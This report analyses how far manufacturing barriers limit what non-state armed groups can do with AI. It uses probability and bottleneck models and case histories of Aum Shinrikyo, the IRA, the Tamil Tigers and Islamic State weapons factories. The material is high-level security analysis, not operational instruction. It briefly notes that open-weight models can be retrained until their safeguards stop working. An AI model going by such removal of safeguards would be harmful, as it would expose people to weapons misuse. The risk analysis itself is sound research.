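# How much manufacturing barriers limit what non-state groups can do with AI

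## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A manufacturing barrier is a need for materials, tools, skill, space, time or secrecy that makes a weapon hard to produce in working order or in quantity. These barriers entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because programs spread more easily than weapons. Anyone with a copy of a program can make another for almost nothing, whereas a factory needs machines, workers and a steady supply of parts, and police or an air force can find it because it stays in one place. This raises the question of whether manufacturing sets the limit on what non-state actors can do with AI. In this report, non-state actors are people or organisations that use violence without being a government, from a lone attacker to an insurgent army that holds territory.

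Copying is the easier half of the question. Some developers publish their AI models' trained parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that once such an open-weight model is released, nobody can contain it, and others can retrain it until its built-in safeguards stop working. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, also found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warned that several developers could no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risks from their models, and that others were about to release similarly capable models with open weights.

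An armed group does not always need its own factory, because it can rely on commercial supply, meaning finished goods, parts and materials that anyone can buy on the open market. Some of these are dual-use goods, such as camera drones, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve a weapons programme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that nobody can stop the code from spreading, so states should keep such machines from reaching armed groups in large numbers. Whether that would limit the harm depends on what else constrains a group.

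### From intention to attack

Once someone has decided to attack, four stages remain: knowledge, acquisition, production and delivery. Knowledge covers what to build or buy and how to use it. Acquisition means getting the materials, parts and tools. Production means turning them into working weapons, in the number the attacker wants. Delivery means getting the weapon to the target and making it work there. A group that buys or receives finished weapons skips most of production, which is one reason the same group can seem far more dangerous with some kinds of weapon than with others.

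*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack more finely, into six stages, and labels each by its main barrier. Only the planning stage is mainly limited by information. Two stages depend mainly on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice and working beside others that written instructions do not fully convey. Two more have mainly physical barriers, and the last has institutional ones, namely screening and surveillance. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* draws a single line across its diagram where planning ends and physical work begins. When someone describes what an AI system contributes to an attack, it helps to check which side of that line the contribution falls on.

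The decision whether to attack also reduces the number of groups that try. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that groups with close ties to a local population risk losing recruits, money and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. On their reading of the history, groups that lacked the knowledge to build a weapon usually also lacked resources, organisation and the ability to carry out a plan.

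### Who the attackers are

One person acting alone has to carry out every stage. A small cell can divide the work, but more people might then reveal the plan. A group that holds territory has space for workshops and time to try again after mistakes. A group with a state sponsor, a government that gives it weapons, parts, training or money, may not have to go through the production stage.

Other authors draw the boundaries differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) counts up to five people as a "lone wolf", provided that no state or terrorist organisation directs them, and gives them a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. Righetti's scale runs up to world-class teams with as much as $10 billion, which are probably governments or close to it.

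Most terrorist violence happens outside the places where people usually imagine the lone attacker, which suggests that most of it does not come from lone individuals. Kempkey and colleagues cite recent editions of the Global Terrorism Index, which found that about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict. Fighters there can learn things they could not learn from a download, such as how to use a weapon against an enemy who is adapting to it.

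The same AI system therefore helps some actors more than others. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but to remain limited by their own hands-on skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, which lets them turn information into capacity. States gain less relative to what they can already do, though a small improvement to a large programme may matter more in absolute terms. This is a judgement about biology from a literature review, and nobody has measured the gains across all these actors, but the reasoning applies fairly well to other weapons.

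### AI as adviser and AI as component

AI can serve as an adviser or a component in an attack. As an adviser, it answers questions, drafts plans and helps people find out why something failed, but people still do the building. As a component, it is part of the weapon or its control system and does work that an operator would otherwise do, such as steering or recognising a target. The most extreme example of a component is the AI in an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one.

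The usual measure of the adviser's contribution is uplift, the gain in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system over what they could achieve with other available resources, such as the internet. An uplift assessment is a study or judgement of how large that gain is for serious harm. The size of the gain depends on which resources the AI system is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A novice in 2026 already has better search engines and older AI models, so a new model will show more uplift against the 2021 baseline than against the tools that novice already has. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory trials so far that uplift is real but occurs mainly in digital tasks.

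Uplift of this kind is an awkward measure for the component role, because nobody has to learn anything. A more useful measure is the number of people required for a given number of weapons. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let one operator designate a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves. They add that swarms that choose and engage targets with no human input had not yet been used operationally. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* that humans still conduct most drone operations and that this is changing only gradually.

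AI used as an adviser and AI used as a component affect different limits, and two small numerical models illustrate the difference. Numbers in them without a named source are invented.

### When every stage has to succeed

Suppose a small cell wants to build one weapon and use it. It has a chance of 0.2 of acquiring the knowledge, a chance of 0.05 of then getting the materials and producing a working weapon, and a chance of 0.5 of then delivering it. The cell must do all three, so the chances multiply: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. If an AI adviser raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 0.6, the cell's chance of success triples to 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, or three in 200, but it would still fail more than 98 times in 100.

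In this model, the hardest stage is a bottleneck only in the sense that its low number limits how much improving the other stages can help. Tripling any of the three numbers still triples the result. Perfect knowledge would give 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so an adviser that supplies only knowledge can never raise the cell's chance above that. Perfect acquisition and production, with knowledge back at 0.2, would give 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Anterola and colleagues are right that very large gains in information may leave the overall chance low while the physical stages stay hard, but those gains still raise it.

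Righetti's central estimate is that if AI systems could coach people through both laboratory work and operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This nearly sevenfold increase is less than one percentage point, but because an epidemic could kill so many people, it corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The inputs are largely expert judgement, and the 90% ranges for the two probabilities (0.02% to 1.4%, and 0.15% to 13%) overlap.

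The multiplying model goes wrong most easily when the stages depend on each other. Suppose that one group in ten can pass stage A and one in ten can pass stage B. If passing one stage is unrelated to passing the other, one group in a hundred passes both. If the same skilled groups pass both, the answer is one in ten. To avoid this error, each stage's number should be the chance of passing it for groups that have already passed the earlier stages. Anterola and colleagues use conditional numbers of this kind and set them separately for each level of actor, since a team with the skill for one laboratory stage probably has some of the skill for the next.

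A model with a single route also understates the danger wherever real substitutes exist. If the cell has two independent ways through acquisition and production, each with a chance of 0.05, its chance of getting through those stages is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.0975, and its overall chance nearly doubles. Supply controls that close one of the two routes leave the other open. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a related weakness in its own models of computer attacks. They treat each stage as either succeeding or failing, so they miss a partial success that makes a later stage harder or easier.

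A small chance of success per attempt can become a serious risk for a country when there are many attempts. If groups make 100 independent attempts a year, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt gives a 39% chance of at least one success that year, and a 1.5% chance gives 78%. For this reason, Kempkey and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues both estimate expected harm by multiplying how often people try, how often they succeed, and how much damage a success does. Real attempts are not independent, because a group that fails may learn from the failure or its members may go to prison.

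The number of steps also affects who the attacker is likely to be. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a world with many weak actors and few powerful ones, in which more powerful actors are more likely to pass each step. In an invented example, one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and a thousand weak actors have a 0.2 chance each. Over six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.53 for the strong actor and 0.06 for all the weak actors combined. Over two steps, the figures are 0.81 and 40. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on actors.

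So anything that removes steps shifts the danger towards weaker groups, which are more numerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, could ease four of the seven steps to a biological attack, and argues that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain. The paper calls this judgement subjective, and attackers would still have to complete the easier steps. Buying a finished product comes closer to removing a step entirely.

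### When the smallest limit decides

The multiplying model describes whether an attack happens but explains little about its scale, and the claim about factories is mostly about scale. Scale can mean the number of weapons used at once, attacks per month or casualties, and one can increase without the others. The example below counts weapons used at once.

A binding constraint is the limit that determines the result at a given moment, so easing any other limit changes nothing. Suppose a group has 40 armed drones but only 10 trained operators, and each drone needs its own operator. The group can use only 10 drones, so operators are the binding constraint, and buying more drones would not help. If software then removes the need for operators, the group can use all 40, and the supply of drones becomes the binding constraint.

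| Situation | Operators needed | Drones held | Drones used at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators | one per drone | 40 | 10 |
| 10 operators, supply cut | one per drone | 15 | 10 |
| Autonomous drones | none | 40 | 40 |
| Autonomous drones, supply cut | none | 15 | 15 |

Cutting supply from 40 drones to 15 doesn't affect the group with operators, but it removes more than half the strength of the group without them. A harsher cut, to 8 drones for example, would weaken both groups because neither could use more than 8. The example gives one reason why supply controls could work against autonomous weapons even if they achieved little in the past. Autonomy makes a group more dependent on supply, but also more dangerous if the supply continues.

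Economists call this a Leontief production function. In the notation of *Economic Networks* (2022), output is x = min{γ₁z₁, ..., γₙzₙ}, where each z is the amount of an input and each γ is the output that one unit of it can support. For operators who fly one drone each, γ is 1. Full autonomy would make γ infinite, but a smaller increase can be enough to make drones the limiting input. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns one operator to a raid by five bombers to save manpower. At that rate, 10 operators could handle 50 drones, and the group in the example would run out of drones before it ran out of operators.

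There is some evidence that state armies run short of skilled drone operators before they run short of drones. The Jerusalem Post opinion piece *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them* argues this. Kryzhanivska describes experienced Ukrainian pilots who routinely fly missions of 15 to 25 kilometres with drones that an inexperienced soldier may struggle to fly more than a few kilometres. An armed group without a defence industry behind it may well run short of something other than operators first.

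A missing input can often be replaced, which the smallest-limit model rules out. *In and out of lockdown* (2021), a model of how shocks pass between industries, compares five assumptions about substitution. Shortages cause the most bottlenecks when firms must use inputs in fixed proportions and the fewest when they can swap them freely. Even under free substitution, other inputs in the model cannot make up for missing labour, whereas an autonomous weapon does make up for it. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) treats production methods as fixed in the short run but allows for firms replacing missing inputs once they have adapted. A supply cut that works at first may therefore stop working by its second year.

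Stockpiling complicates the count further. A group that receives 15 single-use drones a month can make 15 single-drone attacks a month, or save the drones for three months and launch all 45 on one day, if it has enough operators or the drones don't need them. The restriction then limits attacks per month but not the size of the largest attack. For some weapons, the number built is also a poor guide to the number of casualties. A pathogen that spreads from person to person multiplies after its release, so an attacker who managed to release one would not need mass production.

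## Groups that built their own weapons and groups that failed, 1970s to 2000s

Armed groups tried to make their own weapons long before AI models could advise them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, but its nerve agent killed people on several occasions. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, had much less money but built usable mortars for over twenty years. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, made weapons in territory they governed. Aum could buy almost anything it wanted and still had limited success, which suggests that materials were not the main limit.

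### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts about 4,000 members by 1989, and about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the cult's membership at about 50,000, including its Russian followers, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Asahara preached that an apocalypse was coming, and after the cult won almost no votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, its leaders set out to hasten it.

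Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult and exchanged letters with them. A second edition (2012) added new analysis. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had caused casualties. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS project, writes that nobody seems to have questioned the key members in any detail about the biological programme before the project began. So the evidence rests heavily on what a few people, some of them on death row, remembered about failures from nearly twenty years earlier.

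Aum Shinrikyo made two main biological attempts, with botulinum toxin from 1990 and with anthrax from 1992. In the first, members produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid and sprayed it near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and other targets. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident, and the police noticed nothing. In the second, members produced another 10 to 20 tons, again with no known human casualties. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that Aum never had a dangerous organism.

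The leaders had reason to suspect this. Their first product had no effect when they tested it on animals, and they used it anyway. In 1993 they resumed mass production without evidence that what they were making was harmful. They had enough space, equipment and raw materials to make hundreds of tons, so volume clearly did not limit the programme.

Danzig and colleagues trace much of the failure to how the cult worked. It had ample money, information and materials but lacked people with the right skills. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and according to Bleek lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. The cult kept the work secret among trusted insiders, which excluded better-qualified people and hid the reasons for failures. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that an order might lead investigators back to it. Rank counted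 for more than expertise. Senior leaders did the daily work themselves, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported from the study's launch, and they rushed it when Asahara wanted something quickly.

The police once interrupted the cult's weapons work without knowing about it. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The other leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the chemical and biological facilities. The biological programme did not resume in earnest until 1992.

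The chemical programme had the same leader and money and much of the same haste, but it killed people. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people in the attack and its immediate aftermath. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injured, while *Study*, a Fox News report on the CNAS project, gives more than 6,000 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The injury counts include many people who went to hospital with slight symptoms or none, so deaths measure the attack's scale more reliably.

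Aum had wanted to make far more. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* describes a sophisticated clandestine plant and more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients. But Danzig and colleagues, who could draw on the later interviews, report that the laboratory made nerve agent and the factory never reached production. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and members hurried to get rid of the evidence. The sarin for the Tokyo attack came from a small batch that they made in a few days, hoping to head off a police raid.

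This is the best evidence in Aum's history that a group can make a little of something and still be unable to make a lot. It is weaker evidence that cutting off supplies stops such a group, since Aum already had the ingredients. A shortage of skilled people, rushed work and fear of the police seem to better explain why it failed to make more.

Danzig attributed the gap between Aum's chemical and biological programmes partly to the kind of skill each one needs. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that for biological work "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a chemist with the right training can follow a recipe. Aum's chief chemist had that training, but the cult's biologists had degrees in neighbouring subjects that turned out not to be close enough.

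According to Bleek, the cult leader Asahara decided that American talk about the danger of bioterrorism was a trick to lure groups like Aum into wasting their time.

### The Provisional IRA's mortars

The Provisional IRA killed roughly 1,700 people between its formation in 1969 and its final ceasefire in 1997, mostly with guns and bombs. Its mortars caused only a small share of those deaths, but they are a rare case of one armed group working on the same weapon for decades. Ackerman's *The Provisional Irish Republican Army* traces that work through almost all of the group's operational life. According to Ackerman, tactical need prompted the programme, and good organisational practice and access to materials made it possible.

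As the army and police fortified their bases, gunmen and car bombs could no longer get close, so the group built mortars that could fire over the walls. The first versions appeared in the early 1970s. They were inaccurate, many shells did not explode, and they endangered the people who fired them. The group kept changing the design, and by the mid-1990s the British security forces had given numbers to at least fifteen models.

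The results remained uneven. In February 1985 an attack on the police station in Newry killed nine officers. In February 1991 a shell exploded in the garden of 10 Downing Street, a short distance from where the prime minister was meeting senior ministers, but killed nobody. Three years later the group fired on Heathrow airport three times within a week, and none of the shells exploded, either because they were faulty or because they were designed not to.

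Several features of the IRA's organisation helped it develop weapons, and Aum had hardly any of them. The IRA's general headquarters ran specialised departments, including one for engineering. The people who designed and built the mortars were mostly not the people who fired them, so the group did not usually lose its builders when members were arrested after an attack. Local units could report what had gone wrong, and the builders could take account of it in the next model. The border also helped, because the British army could not follow the group into the Republic of Ireland. The IRA hid workshops and tested weapons in quiet countryside there, although the Irish police raided some of these sites.

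Mortars were also easier to learn to build by trial and error. The people who fire a mortar can see when a shell misses or fails to explode, and they can try a changed version a few weeks later. Someone inexperienced may not be able to tell a dangerous batch of bacteria from a harmless one by looking at it. The IRA became more ambitious gradually, from one model to the next, whereas Aum's leaders went straight from an untested culture to production by the ton.

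The IRA was building its own mortars before Libya shipped it large quantities of guns and explosives in the mid-1980s, and it continued to build them afterwards. It also kept making bombs after governments restricted the sale of some fertilisers.

The IRA's workshops never produced weapons on anything like an army's scale, and a typical attack used a handful of shells at once. But the binding constraint may have been something other than manufacturing. The IRA had only a few hundred active members at a time for much of the conflict, and each attack put some of them at risk of arrest. It also depended on a local population whose support it could lose by killing too many civilians. If a workshop had made ten times as many mortars, most of them might have stayed in hidden stores.

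### The Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam fought the Sri Lankan government from 1983 to 2009. For much of that time they governed parts of the island's north and east, where they ran courts and a police force and collected taxes. Their workshops could therefore stay in one place for years, with staff who did little else.

The Tamil Tigers made mines, grenades and mortars, and produced the simpler weapons in quantity. Their naval wing built small boats, some of them for suicide attacks, and changed the designs as the Sri Lankan navy adapted. They got more complicated weapons from other sources. India trained and armed Tamil militants in the 1980s before sending its own troops against the Tigers in 1987. Supporters abroad raised money, agents bought arms on the international market, and the group's own ships carried them to Sri Lanka. The Tigers also captured artillery from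 the army.

In March 2007 the Tamil Tigers became one of very few non-state actors to carry out an air raid with crewed aircraft. They used light civilian planes instead of building their own, an early example of an armed group using dual-use goods to skip the hardest part of production. The raid hit an air base beside Colombo's international airport and killed three airmen. The air wing carried out several more raids in the next two years, but it had only a few planes, too few to have much effect on the war.

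The Tigers kept their workshops until the army overran the north in 2008 and 2009. By then the navy had also sunk several of their supply ships, so it is difficult to say how much the loss of either source of weapons contributed to their defeat.

The Tigers also show that a capable group may choose not to pursue a weapon. In 1990 they used chlorine gas against an army camp. They had the people, space and money to develop this further, but there is no good evidence that they did. Kempkey and colleagues' point about groups with close ties to a population may apply to the Tigers, who claimed to be a government in waiting and relied on Tamils abroad for money. Someone who looked only at results might mistake the lack of later gas attacks for a technical failure.

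### Learning as the missing ingredient

Brian Jackson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has offered a general explanation of why groups with similar aims end up with such different weapons. He began with a 2001 article on how terrorist groups acquire technology, which drew on research on private companies. A company that buys a machine still has to learn to use it, and some companies are much better at this than others. The same is true of armed groups that get a new weapon or a manual.

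In 2005 RAND published a two-volume study of this kind of learning, *Aptitude for Destruction*, by Jackson, Baker and colleagues. Volume 1 breaks learning down into four processes: a group has to acquire knowledge, interpret it, distribute it to the members who need it, and store it so that it survives the loss of any one person. Volume 2 describes learning as the link between what a group wants to do and its ability to do it, and applies this to five cases, including Aum, the Provisional IRA and Hizballah, the Lebanese group sponsored by Iran.

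The IRA's advantage over Aum lay mostly in the later of the four processes. Aum was good at acquiring information but failed at interpretation and storage. Its leaders saw tests and attacks fail and did not work out why, and only a few insiders had the little practical skill the group possessed. The IRA's headquarters could pass a new model to several local units, and its engineers trained successors. Easier access to written information would have helped both groups with acquisition but done much less for the other three processes.

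A later RAND book by Jackson and other researchers, *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), studied how the IRA, the Tigers and groups in the Palestinian territories and Southeast Asia responded to new government defences. The groups changed their tactics, changed or replaced their technology, avoided the defence, or attacked it. A group's ability at one moment is therefore a poor guide to its ability after a few years of practice against the same barrier. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) concludes that authorities can judge threats more accurately if they understand how groups learn.

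Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in the 2012 article *Barriers to bioweapons* that gathering the information and expertise for a biological weapon is not enough to guarantee success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same name develops the argument from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It compares the large programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union with the smaller secret ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. Results in these programmes rarely matched the investment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers lack of access to specialised knowledge the greatest barrier, because living organisms behave unpredictably and respond to small differences in handling.

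Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and describe two kinds of tacit knowledge in its account. People could put the first kind into words, but they need direct contact to notice what has to be said. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and passes between people only when they work together for a long time. Written protocols are incomplete for the same reason. Laboratories usually modify the protocols they receive and rarely write down the changes.

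The reviewers' most telling example comes from legitimate research, a 2012 influenza study that set off a public argument about whether terrorists could copy it. The eight-page article drew on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team working in one place. The American and Soviet weapons programmes also had difficulty reproducing work when they moved it between their own sites. They suffered long delays and repeated failures even though they had the documents, the budgets and often the staff. Aum also lost practical know-how when security concerns forced it to move its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

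In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, management matters as much as individual skill. She separates conditions inside a programme, such as whether managers rule by trust or fear and whether the team's skills fit together, from conditions outside it, such as political priority and foreign help. Secrecy particularly damages the internal conditions because it stops people from talking to colleagues who might recognise their problem. Pandora Report's *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), a review of her book, welcomes it as a correction to the popular belief that governments and terrorist groups can easily build bioweapons and inevitably will.

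The Soviet case does not quite fit the thesis. Rigid planning, scarcity and secrecy led Soviet staff to follow procedures for their own sake and sometimes to fake results, but the programme still produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons. A superpower could evidently make up for bad organisation with people, money and decades of work. Aum had some of the money, but only a few suitable people and about five years.

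Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument still held after recent advances in gene editing, which came too late for the book to cover. Eden left the question open, and wanted to know how often the new tools fail in use and what skill they still require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer, in a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), was that new tools, including AI, create problems of their own that take new expertise to solve.

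### How far a few cases can carry the argument

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a biological weapon capable of mass casualties may be far harder to make than many people had assumed, since the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek agrees that bioterrorism is harder than popular accounts suggest, but thinks that Aum's struggles had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept.

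There are too few cases to settle this by counting. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. If a well-funded programme had a 45% chance of success, five in a row would still all fail about one time in twenty, so even five known failures would not rule out a high success rate, and a single failure rules out almost nothing.

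The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the Bureau was right, the case fits the argument about tacit knowledge well, because one person with years of practice and a professional laboratory succeeded where a rich cult had failed. It also shows that a skilled attacker may need little organisation or money.

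The record also leaves out an unknown number of cases. A group that considers a weapon for a month and gives up leaves no trace, so the known cases probably overstate how often interested groups make progress. A group that builds a weapon and never uses it may also leave no trace, which would make the known cases understate success. Aum's biological programme might never have come to light if the cult had stopped before it turned to sarin. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a substance falling from one of the cult's buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

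Aum and the IRA were different groups building different weapons, so comparing them can't show whether the group or the weapon explains the outcome. Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes is more informative, because they shared a leader, a budget and a culture of secrecy. Only the chemical programme produced a working weapon, which suggests that biological weapons were harder to make. But Aum's chemists were also better qualified for their work than its biologists were for theirs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task's difficulty from that of the staff's qualifications.

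Bleek adds that any of several problems could have caused Aum's biological program to fail. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude delivery methods would have left most of the intended victims unharmed. Because so many stages were likely to fail, the outcome doesn't show which one was the hardest.

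Aum is weak evidence about the difficulty of biology, because it also handled rifle production badly. It bought rifles from the former Soviet Union, along with equipment to make its own, and Bleek finds the same short attention span and neglect of technical difficulties in that effort as in its biological work. The group's other projects were peculiar. Members looked into plasma guns and machines to cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats its nuclear and chemical plans as attempts at complex engineering.

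Some of its problems, though, would affect any group that builds weapons in secret. Such a group has to choose between trusted people and qualified ones, and has to limit whom it asks for help. Secrecy also hurt the Soviet programme, which didn't have to fear the police. The IRA managed to work under these limits, but its weapon gave quick and obvious feedback, and its members could hide across the border.

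Danzig and colleagues did not conclude that such groups are harmless. CNAS (2011) quotes a newspaper column on the study that compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty and some are loaded. The comparison seems fair for this record, in which one badly run cult failed repeatedly with one kind of weapon and then killed people with another.

These cases give mixed support to the claim about factories. Aum was not stopped by a lack of materials, so a tighter supply would not have addressed what limited it at the time. The IRA's mortars remained few, perhaps because the group had little use for more. Only the Tigers produced simple weapons in bulk. They had territory, permanent workshops and full-time staff, and they bought or captured most of what was harder to make.

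## The Islamic State's factories and bought drones, 2014 to 2017

The Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and governed them as a self-declared caliphate. By the end of 2017 it had lost nearly all of that land. During those years it acquired far more weapons than Aum Shinrikyo or the Provisional IRA ever did. It made mortar rounds and rockets in its own factories, and it bought small camera drones and turned them into bombers.

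### The workshops of east Mosul

In November 2016 Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation that traces weapons from war zones back to their sources, sent a team into the eastern outskirts of Mosul with the Iraqi army. Its report, *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016), describes six production sites the team visited in six days. They ranged from workshops of about 30 square metres to foundries of about 10,000. The team recorded more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of production, and over 500 finished mortar rounds that Iraqi forces had picked up on the battlefield.

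Each site did one part of the work and passed the unfinished weapon to the next, which might be some distance away. A central office for standards and quality control issued the specifications and kept inspectors in every factory. Managers used printed forms to record the number of weapons made and rejected, the reasons for any stoppage, and staff injuries. When the team measured one type of rocket, its dimensions matched the written specification exactly. This uniformity was useful in battle because a round from one workshop would fit a launcher from another.

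The team estimated that the group had made tens of thousands of these munitions in the months before the battle for Mosul. It based the estimate on the unfinished weapons and the labels, which are good evidence for the order of magnitude but could not distinguish 20,000 from 80,000. Most of the finished rounds carried production dates in October 2016, when the offensive had already begun, so the factories were getting new ammunition to the front within weeks. The same organisation had examined workshops in Fallujah earlier in 2016 and concluded, according to Rudaw's *‘Quasi-industrial scale’ manufacturing of ISIS weapons found in Fallujah*, that single workshops had made many thousands of weapons within months. After Mosul it decided that "quasi-industrial" was too weak a term, although it used the term again in 2020.

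Through its forms and inspectors, the Islamic State did much of what Jackson's research at RAND describes as organisational learning. It shared knowledge between workshops and stored it so that it would survive the death of any one engineer. The investigators also found examination papers from structured weapons courses. Aum Shinrikyo had no comparable system of forms, inspectors and courses.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *How ISIS Produced Its Cruel Arsenal on an Industrial Scale*, a reprinted New York Times report, traces the Islamic State's arms programmes to the insurgents who fought American forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2011 and had years of practice in making bombs. James Beavan, then the executive director of Conflict Armament Research, told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that most of the group's commanders were former Iraqi military or intelligence officers. So for this kind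 of weapon, at least, the Islamic State already had the tacit knowledge that Aum's biologists lacked.

Its leaders also wanted factories as a matter of policy. HSToday quotes a text on the administration of the Islamic State, from as early as 2013, that called for local arms production and independence from arms dealers. The group did not gain that independence, and Beavan described its factories as a supplement to weapons captured from the Iraqi and Syrian armies or taken from Syrian rebels supplied by foreign backers. The group could probably have fought without its factories, though with less firepower.

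### Land, seized machinery and an open border

These factories are strong evidence that non-state groups can mass-produce weapons. No government ran them, and Conflict Armament Research concluded that a highly organised group with full access to commercial markets can operate "largely independently". Solomon Black, a US State Department official who analysed the group's weapons, told the New York Times that the output was unlike anything seen before from a non-state force.

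In 2016 the Islamic State was "non-state" mainly because no government recognised it. It taxed and policed several million people. A group in hiding could not have run a foundry of 10,000 square metres or moved half-finished shells by road between specialised plants. The case shows that production does not need a recognised government, but it fits rather well with the claim that production needs control of land and the people on it.

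The group got most of its industrial base by capturing cities in 2014, when it took over factories and workshops with heavy presses and computer-controlled machine tools, as well as at least one technical college and a university laboratory. A report in the Oman Observer describes a former cement plant south of Mosul where the group used the existing machines to make mortars and rockets. Buying and installing such equipment in secret would have taken years, if it was possible at all. Iraq's earlier industrial investment, which the group got for nothing, explains a good part of the group's speed.

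Raw materials, however, had to be replenished, because captured stocks run out. Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) found that the group relied heavily on resupply from outside its territory until at least 2016. Some goods reached the battlefield within six months of leaving a factory in Europe or Asia. An earlier Conflict Armament Research study of components from the group's roadside bombs identified 50 commercial entities in 20 countries along the supply chain. The last stages of the network were more local. Most of the bomb components seem to have come lawfully from suppliers in Iraq or neighbouring countries, and most of the materials for the Mosul factories came from the Turkish domestic market.

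Conflict Armament Research traced many apparently unrelated shipments to small groups of relatives who traded near the border crossings in southern Turkey. It has no evidence that they knew whom they were supplying. It describes these groups as choke points, and thinks authorities might have interrupted the flow of goods, particularly in 2015, if they had spotted them early enough. Beavan said the border between southern Turkey and Islamic State territory had been more or less open for a long time, while the Syrian Kurdish border was tightly sealed.

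Losing one crossing did not stop the group's supply. It brought supplies through the Syrian town of Tal Abyad until Kurdish-led forces captured the town in June 2015. That September and December, bulk shipments reached another crossing about 160 kilometres west, and the investigators later found material from those shipments in workshops around Mosul. The factories were still producing at a high rate more than a year after Tal Abyad fell.

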